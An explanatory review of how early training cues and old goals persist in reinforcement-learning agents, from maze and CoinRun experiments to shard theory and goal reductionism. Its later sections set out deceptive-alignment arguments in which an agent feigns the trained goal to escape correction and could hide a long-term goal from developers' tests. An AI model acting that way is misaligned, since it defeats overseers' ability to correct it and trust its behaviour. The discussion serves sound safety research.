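### What the new goal left in place

One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It ended up going for crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, which an agent trained only on the red cross did not have. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the old goal had a much higher value at the end of training than it did in matched agents whose old goal had a different feature in its place.

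Training put little pressure on the agents to drop their old preference. Without a distractor, each training maze contained a single object, so an agent that still preferred blue diamonds never encountered one while it trained on red crosses, and the preference never reduced its reward. The result shows that learning a new goal doesn't by itself erase an old one, but not that the old preference would survive in mazes where following it lost reward. Agents that follow a cue at a small positive α do encounter such mazes, and with the dish at α = 0.001 they gradually gave up the cue.

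When the goals shared a feature, the old goal also affected what the agent learned about the new one. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Overall, the two-stage agents valued a shared feature more than they would have if it had appeared only in the new goal. They valued the new goal's other feature much less than agents whose two goals shared no feature did.

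The training curves suggest a reason. When the goal changed, reward usually dropped and then recovered quickly. In some runs it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. An agent that goes to anything red will collect red crosses from the first episode, so it has little to gain from learning about crosses.

As a result, the order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature. The agents often valued the cross shape much less if it came in the second goal than in the first. When the goals shared no feature, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

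### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training changes them.

In the simplest version, each latent variable is the value of one colour or shape, and an object's value v is the sum for its two features. The probability p that the simulated agent reaches an object when nothing else is in the maze is 1 / (1 + e^−v). Training on a goal means adjusting the latent variables by gradient ascent to increase

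J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The term h(p) is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half, and τ sets its weight. The entropy term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The slope of J with respect to p is 1 − τv, so training stops when the goal's value, v, reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a target value of about 1.43 and about an 81 percent chance of reaching a lone goal.

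The full version adds a saliency matrix, S. It sets how quickly the simulated agent learns each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others. If w is the list of latent variables and φ marks the goal's features with ones, the goal's value is φ · Sw, and training to convergence gives

new w = old w + [(1/τ − φ · S(old w)) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The numerator is the shortfall between the goal's current value and the target. Geometrically, the rule is a projection that moves the latent variables by the shortest route to a point where the goal has the target value. If all features are equally salient, the goal's colour and shape each receive half of the shortfall.

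In this example, all features are equally salient and start at zero, and the target value is 4. Training on a red cross splits the shortfall of 4 equally, so red and cross each get 2. A red diamond then starts with a value of 2 because it is red. Training on it splits the remaining shortfall of 2 equally, which raises red to 3 and diamond to 1. The cross stays at 2 because it isn't part of the new goal.

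| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Both goals at once | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 4 |

Training on the red cross first halves the final value of the diamond feature, which would have reached 2 if the agent had trained on the red diamond alone. The red cross also ends with a higher value than the red diamond, 5 compared with 4, although all the recent training was on the red diamond. If the goals are a blue cross and a red diamond instead, all four features end at 2 in either order. This fits the finding that order mattered little when the goals shared no feature.

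Psychologists call this pattern blocking. If an animal has already learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that is later added to the tone. Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts blocking because learning in the model depends on how far the outcome differs from what the animal expected.

Unequal salience changes the amounts. With the fitted strengths for red (4.5), cross (8.9) and diamond (3.5), the same target of 4 and no spillover between features, training on a red cross alone gives cross a value of 2.65. If training on a red diamond comes first, cross reaches only 1.16, a loss of more than half. In the opposite order, diamond reaches 1.16 instead of the 1.75 it would get from training on a red diamond alone, a loss of about a third. Diamond is a weak feature, so training on a red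 diamond puts most of the value on red and leaves less for cross to gain. In this model, the value already attached to the shared colour blocks the new shape, not the salience of the old shape.

### How much of this depends on order

Brown and Young compared the full model with versions that lacked some of its information. They scored each by how far its predicted choices differed from the agents' real ones, so lower numbers are better:

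| Version | Fitted to and tested on all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of goals | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Treats every outcome as equally likely | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

Leaving out the earlier goal made the predictions much worse, so history mattered. Leaving out only the order made very little difference. When fitted to all the agents, the version without order lost about 1 percent of the full model's improvement over a baseline that treats every outcome as equally likely. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but explains only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not fully capture the effect.

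Order matters somewhat more in the right-hand column, where the loss is nearly 9 percent. Order doesn't apply to one-stage agents, so fitting to them alone should give both versions the same settings. When fitted to all the agents, the version without order can adjust its 57 settings to compensate for the omission.

The averages also include many agents for which the order of training could hardly matter. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors, only 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature. The effect of order can therefore be substantial for those 40 agents and still account for little of the total.

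Each training sequence produced only one agent, so single cases such as the red diamond followed by the red cross need repeating with other random seeds. All the agents used the same convolutional network, learning algorithm and kind of maze, and none trained on more than two goals. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so the model cannot represent an agent that seeks red crosses but is indifferent to other red things and other crosses.

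### Why the new feature stays weak

Brown and Young point to two known effects that could explain their results, gradient starvation and loss of plasticity. These make different predictions.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation and showed that frequent features can slow the learning of rarer ones. In one experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs by the brightness of altered pictures and failed to learn about details such as whiskers, which were still in the pictures.

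*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses how this happens in classifiers. Each training example changes the weights in proportion to its remaining error. If a network gives two classes equal probability, the error is 0.5. Once one feature gives the correct class a score of 4, the error falls to about 0.018, and the training signal for every other feature in that example is about 28 times smaller. Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second.

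In a small demonstration, a network learned to tell apart two groups of points on a plane. When a straight line could barely separate the groups, the network used horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Longer training didn't change this, and neither did several standard remedies.

The theory covers classifiers, but policy gradients have a similar property. When an agent already takes the right action almost every time, the gradient of that action's log-probability is small. A good critic also predicts the reward, so the difference between actual and predicted reward, which scales the update, is small too. Training therefore does little to teach an agent the shape of red crosses if it already finds them by their colour.

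Reinforcement learning may make starvation harder to escape. A classifier that is confidently wrong gets a large correction, because the label identifies the right answer. An agent that confidently goes to the wrong object learns only that it got no reward. It has to try the other object to learn that doing so brings a reward. An agent that strongly follows the cue seldom does this, which could slow its learning even on distinguishing levels.

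Loss of plasticity is a general decline in a network's ability to learn. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills. As *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out, a network may keep its old skills and still become worse at learning new ones.

The effect does occur with PPO. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained agents in rounds, each on 100 levels of a gridworld or CoinRun. They compared networks that kept their weights between rounds with networks that started afresh. The networks that kept their weights did worse, even when the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones. In the gridworld, the decline was associated with larger weights and more dead units, which no longer respond to any input. Continually pulling the weights back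 towards their starting distribution helped, but resetting only the final layer was not enough.

In Brown and Young's agents, the new feature was much weaker when the old and new goals shared a feature than when they did not, even though both groups had the same amount of earlier training. Gradient starvation predicts this difference, whereas loss of plasticity alone should have made both groups learn the new goal poorly. The agents also recovered quickly after most changes of goal, which suggests that their networks could still learn.

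Loss of plasticity could still have made a smaller contribution. Repeating the two-stage training with one of the remedies that worked for Juliani and Ash could show whether it did. If agents still learned little about crosses after training on a red diamond, loss of plasticity couldn't be the main reason.

### The primacy bias

Other research on early experience has measured how well agents perform after a change rather than what they prefer. Much of it builds on *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022), which defines the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

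The agents used soft actor-critic, a method that stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. In the most extreme experiment, an agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run collected 100 data points and then updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone. It had still not recovered after nearly a million more steps of experience. In a milder case, an agent that made nine updates per step also performed badly, but a new agent that started with the failing agent's stored data learned quickly. This showed that the problem was in the old agent's networks, not its data. Resetting the networks periodically while keeping the data raised the typical score on a set of simulated control tasks from 501 to 656.

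Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) later questioned this explanation in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They repeated the extreme experiment on a simpler task and found that the critic's predictions had grown enormous, even for situations the agent had already experienced, where overfitting should have made them accurate. The agents could still learn afterwards, but only slowly. When they limited the size of the critic's internal features, the predictions stayed reasonable and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed.

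This failure probably has little to do with the maze agents' persistent preferences. Hussing and colleagues trace it to overestimating the value of actions the agent hadn't tried, but PPO's critic predicts the return from a situation without scoring each action separately. Brown and Young's agents also made only ten passes over each batch of experience before discarding it.

According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers had largely turned from explaining plasticity loss by early overfitting to explaining it by measurable causes such as dead units and growing weights. They still haven't agreed on a cause, and *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise one as unknown. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) links plasticity loss in PPO to how widely an agent varies its actions,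 but it studied continuous movements rather than the four moves available in a maze. In the noisy control tasks of *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026), plasticity loss was greatest early in training, but unstable value learning did more harm in the hardest settings.

### Old features that are nearly good enough

An older idea fits the maze results better. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that networks reuse features they have already learned if those are useful for the new task, even when better ones are available. They called the reused features legacy features.

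In one test of this idea, researchers trained an image classifier first on altered data and then on correct data. To measure how useful the early features were, the researchers froze those features and retrained only the last layer on the correct data. Features that gave about 30 percent accuracy did little lasting harm, but those that gave about 60 percent left the fully retrained network noticeably worse on new images. The network apparently replaced useless features but kept mediocre ones.

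A cue is a mediocre feature, since it works on most levels but fails on a few. The shared colour in the two-stage mazes was similar, because it was enough to find the new goal but didn't fully describe it. The evidence about features comes from image classification, but Igl and colleagues also found that PPO agents did better on new Procgen levels when a fresh network periodically learned to imitate the agent and then replaced it.

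Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, give a similar explanation. They distinguish loss of plasticity, where a network can no longer fit its training data well, from primacy bias, where it fits the new data but generalises worse than a fresh network would. They attribute primacy bias to a failure to overwrite old features. Temporarily making each update larger relative to the weights helped networks replace those features and improved results in several settings, including reinforcement learning. Larger updates might also weaken an old preference for blue diamonds, or strengthen a new one for crosses, but the study didn't measure preferences.

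Early learning doesn't always persist. In an experiment in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026), a network first learned to classify images of digits by supervised training, with some digits much rarer than others. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The more uneven the first stage had been, the longer the network took to master the rare digits. But long training on mostly rare digits also made it forget the common ones. One likely reason for the difference from the mazes is that making one digit a more probable answer makes the others less probable, whereas an agent can learn to go to red crosses without learning to avoid blue diamonds it never sees.

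Nguyen and colleagues saw related effects when they trained language models on reasoning problems. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones, and the models' internal features changed very little.

The timing of early experience may matter too, although the evidence is thin. In *On the Importance of Critical Period in Multi-stage Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2022) gave agents in a 3D game extra reward for approaching the right object, starting after 1, 2 or 3 million steps. The success rates were 57, 78 and 0 percent in one set of levels, and 90, 83 and 78 percent in a harder set. The best starting time differed between the two sets, and each setting had only three runs, so the results don't establish a fixed critical period.

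The maze results may also not hold for networks of other sizes. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image classifiers on randomly labelled pictures before the real task. Small networks ended up clearly worse than networks of the same size that had started with the real task, even though they were large enough to learn it well. The largest networks were almost unaffected. Early data still had a lasting effect on language models with up to a billion parameters, but the larger models were also trained on more data. These were all supervised tasks, and nobody has repeated the two-stage maze experiments with networks of different sizes.

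Harwani and Zheng reduced the harm by mixing some of the later data into the early stage. In the mazes, this would mean including a few red diamonds while the agent is still learning about red crosses. In the simplified model, training on both goals at once gives diamond a value of 1.33, compared with 1 when the red diamond comes second.

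## What early cue-following implies about how goals form

Two of the most direct results about order seem to disagree. The mouse that Elliott and colleagues trained gave up the corner for the cheese, but one of Brown and Young's agents kept a preference for blue things and diamonds after it had moved on to red crosses. How much we can learn from early habits about what an agent will end up pursuing depends on whether those habits usually last.

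There are three main accounts of what an early habit is. Later goals may grow out of it, and it may even help preserve itself. It may be a temporary solution that further training replaces once the habit lowers reward. Or an agent like the CoinRun one may have only habits that we describe as goals, rather than goals in the sense that worries people.

### Habits as the material of later goals

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory to explain how people come to value things. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes shards as influences on decisions, formed by rewards and activated by particular situations. For example, when someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence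 in similar situations.

REINFORCE trains a network in a similar way, by strengthening the moves that led a mouse to cheese in the top-left corner. If shard theory applies to networks as well as people, "go up and left" is one of the mouse's first shards, and its later goals develop from shards like this one.

A habit could persist through training in two ways. The first requires no foresight. An agent that likes apples goes where the apples are, so most of its rewards come from pursuing apples, and those rewards strengthen the habit further. In the second, the agent understands that training will change what it pursues and acts to prevent that change. Nothing in the game experiments suggests that any agent could do this.

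Some of Elliott and colleagues' mice may have protected their habit in the simple way. The mice lived in an empty grid. The cheese was at a random spot in a fraction α of levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. The mice typically began by moving up or left at random. Many then headed straight for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and later learned to go directly to the cheese. But at α = 0.47 and γ = 0.99, some mice still hadn't learned to do this after 5 billion steps.

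Those mice were losing a lot of reward. A mouse that moves only up and left misses any cheese that starts below it or to its right. With both placed at random on an 11-by-11 grid, it misses the cheese 71 percent of the time, which comes to a third of all levels at α = 0.47. But an episode without reward changes nothing under REINFORCE, and a mouse that almost never moves down or right almost never finds the cheese there. The habit may have lasted because it kept the mouse away from the experience that would have corrected it. Elliott and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

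Brown and Young's agents are weaker evidence of self-protection, because the old preference for blue diamonds carried no penalty in the second stage. Their results do fit the idea that habits accumulate. Agents trained on goals with more varied colours and shapes later pursued a wider range of objects, which wouldn't happen if each new goal simply replaced the last.

### Refining the early policy or replacing it

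Elliott and colleagues think a later policy can work in a fundamentally different way from earlier ones, and that a simpler policy that earns less reward can keep a better one from emerging. They contrast this with the view they consider standard, though rarely spelled out, that later policies refine and add to earlier ones. On that view, an agent that falls short of the best policy just needs better optimization or more computing power.

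Their argument concerns an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads its confidence over many possible policies and shifts it as evidence comes in. After n episodes, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

n × regret + LLC × log n.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex the network's solution is. As the amount of data n grows, regret matters more relative to complexity, so the learner starts with simple policies and moves to complex ones later.

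Elliott and colleagues' average LLC estimates were 107 for the corner policy and 562 for the cheese policy. If the corner policy's regret is higher by 0.3, the learner switches to the cheese policy after about 14,500 episodes. If exceptions are rare and the difference is only 0.003, the switch takes about 2.2 million episodes, roughly 150 times as long, assuming the LLCs stay the same.

So even in this idealized case, training replaces a habit that reduces reward only if the loss is large enough, for long enough, to justify a more complex policy. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that it's an open question how closely real training follows the Bayesian learner.

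Evan Hubinger, who also proposed the experiment behind the corner mazes, describes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) how training might replace old proxies in a much more capable system. In his account, the network develops a new circuit that works out what the training rewards and uses the answer to choose actions. This circuit gets more reward than the old proxies, so training gradually gives it more influence until they disappear.

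It is hard to tell whether the mouse's corner habit disappeared in this way. In the 29 percent of random placements where the cheese is neither below the mouse nor to its right, the corner policy already takes a shortest path to the cheese. The cheese policy could therefore have developed from the corner policy.

Elliott and colleagues' best evidence for a deeper change comes from levels with the cheese in the corner, where both policies are optimal. The average LLC estimate on those levels rose from 103 to 246, which suggests that the network was doing something different even though its reward stayed the same. But a network that kept its corner routine and added another for tracking cheese could also be more complex, so the rise doesn't show that the old routine was gone.

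A simple test would be to remove the cheese and see where the fully trained mouse goes. If it heads for the top left, the habit is probably still there and the cheese normally overrides it. This is plausible because Turner could adjust the pulls of the cheese and the corner separately in a different maze network.

The two results that seemed to disagree are compatible on either account, because the mouse kept encountering levels where going to the corner lost reward, while Brown and Young's agents never had to choose between a blue diamond and a red cross during training. Shard theory and the replacement account differ mainly on what remains inside a network after its behaviour has changed, and the published tests don't settle that.

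### Does the CoinRun agent have a goal?

In the slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun policy as goal-directed. This suggests a more general view, that an AI has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour. Belrose and Pope (2024) call this view goal realism and reject it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that "goal" is just a convenient name for some of the resulting patterns.

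Pope also helped develop shard theory, a similar idea that also begins with heuristics tied to contexts. A shard theorist can add that these heuristics sometimes grow into something more like a goal.

Belrose and Pope illustrate their view with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, which look like small black dots. Nearly every black dot around it is a fly, so a frog that aims at dots eats as well as one that aims at flies, and natural selection can't favour either. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope conclude instead that the frog has no inner goal precise enough to determine whether it is aiming at flies or at dots.

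Their conclusion fits the agents that learned to reach a yellow line. Some of these agents probably relied on a single colour channel, so they were seeking neither yellow things nor lines, although those seemed the natural possibilities.

The CoinRun agent also fits. Its actor ran right, through the end wall, while its critic predicted the most reward beside the wall. If one goal explained everything the agent learned, its actor and critic should have agreed. The actor could still have had a goal of its own, but the rule "move right" describes its behaviour just as well.

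Even a system that uses an internal evaluator may not pursue what the evaluator measures. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the one with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That plan exploits flaws in the scoring, and the planner would have found it without any creative effort to prevent lawsuits.

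The strongest evidence against goal reductionism is that Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' choices between unfamiliar objects from a single ranking. We would expect unrelated habits to produce less orderly choices. But separate attractions to colours and shapes would produce the same order if they added up, so a goal reductionist can accept "it prefers crosses" as a useful summary of such an agent.

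Belrose and Pope are less convincing when they say that systems count as aimed at the right things, in every sense that matters, if they behave well in all the situations they are likely to encounter. CoinRun agents behaved well in every situation that resembled their training. It is hard to predict what happens when the situation changes, and calling the cause a heuristic doesn't make that any easier. Belrose and Pope themselves list as an open question how learned patterns carry over to new situations.

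So goal reductionism seems right for CoinRun, or at least heuristics are enough to explain the evidence. The findings about the order in which habits form still hold, since a habit can form early or late whether or not it counts as a goal. But an agent that only has a habit of running to the right has no reason to protect that habit from future training. Arguments that an AI would resist such changes therefore need it to have a goal in a stronger sense.

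### When a system comes to understand its training

The best-known argument of this kind is about deceptive alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for a system that has its own goal but does what training rewards so that training won't change that goal.

In one example, an agent plays five episodes on a three-by-three grid, and only the first two are training. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B in as many of the five episodes as possible. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the remaining three. An agent with all this information would therefore go to A during training to keep its goal from being changed.

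Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen. The agent must care about what happens after training has changed its weights. It must know that training selects for a particular objective and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of being changed to end eventually.

Once an agent acts in training entirely as if it had the intended goal, its own goal has almost no effect on its behaviour there, so training does little to change that goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect the goal to "crystallize", apart from some random drift. Timing therefore matters, because the agent would keep whatever goal it had when it came to understand its training, even if that goal was still a proxy.

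In a 2022 talk, Hubinger used CoinRun to explain why this might happen. Early in training, an agent learns proxies such as going right, and also how its world works. As long as the coin is usually on the right, perfecting the proxy adds little reward, so a capable agent will probably understand its training before its proxy is perfect. It would then know more about what earns reward than its goal reflects.

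Training could close this gap by tying the agent's goal to its knowledge of the objective. Hubinger thinks it would be easier for training to turn the old proxy into a long-term goal. An agent with a long-term goal of collecting coins has a reason to use everything it knows about its training to score well now, so that it can pursue that goal later.

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith doubts that training could easily turn a short-term goal into a deceptive one. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, works in tiny steps and follows those that raise reward. An agent that cares about coins for slightly longer than before still has no reason to play along with training unless it could escape correction within that time. There may therefore be no gradual path from one goal to the other, although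 Carlsmith doesn't rule it out.

A long-term goal could also arise by accident before the agent understands its training, which would give developers a chance to remove it. Carlsmith explains elsewhere in the same report that they could offer the agent a choice between coins now and more coins later, and train it not to wait. An agent that already understood its training might take the coins now to avoid correction, so the same test could miss its long-term goal.

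Carlsmith also considers an agent that starts with a messy set of local heuristics and settles into a coherent goal only later, perhaps by reflecting on what it really wants. If this happens, habits like those of a CoinRun agent could develop into the kind of goals the timing argument describes, and an agent with no goal early in training could still form one later.

The game experiments bear on only part of the argument:

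| Premise | What the game experiments show |
|---|---|
| An agent acquires a proxy before the intended objective | In some settings, its behaviour follows this order |
| The proxy lasts until the agent understands its training | Some cues last a long time, but no experiment tested for such understanding |
| The agent cares about what happens after the current episode | No evidence |
| The agent knows what training selects for and expects the threat of change to end | No evidence |
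| Playing along preserves the agent's goal | No evidence |

The last premise is uncertain even in theory. Carlsmith calls it "at least non-obvious" that playing along with training would protect a goal as well as the argument requires.

The argument also assumes that the path training takes affects the final model. Hubinger calls this high path dependence and cites evidence on both sides. Copies of the language model BERT trained further on the same data sometimes generalized very differently, but networks trained on arithmetic can spend a long time with poor solutions and still arrive at the exact algorithm. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, under which the order of learning would hardly matter. He argued that deceptive alignment could arise in that case too, because almost any simple long-term goal would be enough to produce it.

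In these games, the training path seems to matter most when the reward doesn't favour either of two solutions, as when different agents used different colour channels to find yellow lines. Elliott and colleagues' mice, by contrast, had a strong incentive to find the cheese, and the runs in which they learned to do so ended in essentially the same policy. An agent that only acts as if it shares the intended objective earns the same training reward as one that does share it. This is closer to the yellow-line case, so path dependence is a reasonable worry, though only by analogy.

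### What if understanding comes first?

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, replies that the dangerous order is unlikely for systems built on language models. Developers first pretrain these models to predict huge amounts of text, and only later train them to follow instructions. By then, a model already has concepts such as following directions and behaving ethically, and training can build its goal from those concepts instead of a separate proxy.

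The concepts don't have to be perfect. Suppose a model aims to follow ethical norms but misunderstands some of them. It doesn't know that its version differs from the intended one, so it can't pretend to follow the intended version while pursuing its own. When the misunderstanding lowers the model's reward, training should correct the concept and thereby improve the goal.

Wheaton's reply works only if the training data contains cases where a proxy and the objective lead to different behaviour. Without such cases, a model can know exactly what the developers want and still earn full reward by pursuing something else.

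Two game results show that an agent can have a concept without forming a goal around it. The CoinRun network that Hilton and colleagues studied had a feature that responded strongly to coins, but its agent ran past them when they were moved. This doesn't contradict Wheaton, because the coin was at the end of every training level. The mice trained with cheese on a dish are harder to reconcile with Wheaton. Their networks received the cheese's position on its own grid from the start, and at α = 0.001 they encountered exceptions to the pairing, but they were still following the dish after 200 million steps.

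The mice don't refute Wheaton either, since they followed the dish less when the experimenters didn't deliberately make it more available than the cheese. Whether an agent follows the objective or a competing cue seems to depend on which is easier to use and how often training separates them.

### Do language models learn in the same order?

The agents in the games began with random weights and had to learn about both the cue and the objective from reward. A pretrained language model may already represent both. The cue may then no longer be easier to learn, which is one of the main reasons to expect it to be learned first. A model that already understands what a correct answer is could learn to give correct answers as easily as long ones.

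Pretraining could also make cues more available, because a language model has already learned a great deal about length, tone and formatting, any of which might accompany reward. It has also learned about machine learning. Carlsmith points out that a capable pretrained model may be close to understanding its own situation before anyone trains it to pursue goals, which would leave little time to correct a bad proxy before it reaches that understanding. Hubinger and Wheaton draw opposite conclusions from the fact that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Wheaton concludes that the model understands the objective early, while Hubinger concludes that it may understand its training when its goal is still a poor proxy.

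Brown and Young designed their two-stage experiments with language models in mind, since developers train these models in several stages. If the pattern they found carries over, habits from an earlier stage that already earn reward will grow stronger and leave less for the model to learn. This would help if pretraining had left the model with good habits, but cause trouble if the model started out relying on a cue that was nearly good enough. The comparison is loose, though, because both stages in the mazes rewarded an agent for reaching an object, and pretraining has no similar reward.

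Some shortcuts in language models have a different cause. Developers often train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Elliott and colleagues note that reward models may learn to give higher scores to longer answers or to lists. If the language model then writes longer answers, length does raise its reward, so it isn't following a cue in the sense used for the mazes. Further training would strengthen this habit, whereas in the mazes it sometimes removed the habit of going to the corner.

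To find out whether the order carries over, researchers would need a task that rewards the intended behaviour and has a cue that usually accompanies it. They could use multiple-choice questions on which the longest option is usually correct, and reward only correct answers. They could then score every checkpoint for both goals, choosing the correct option and choosing the longest, on questions where the longest option is wrong, as in the test for the mice. They would also need to test the model before reinforcement learning begins, once with these questions and once with the same questions in a form where length is no clue to the answer, to see whether it could already find the right answers and whether it already favoured long ones.
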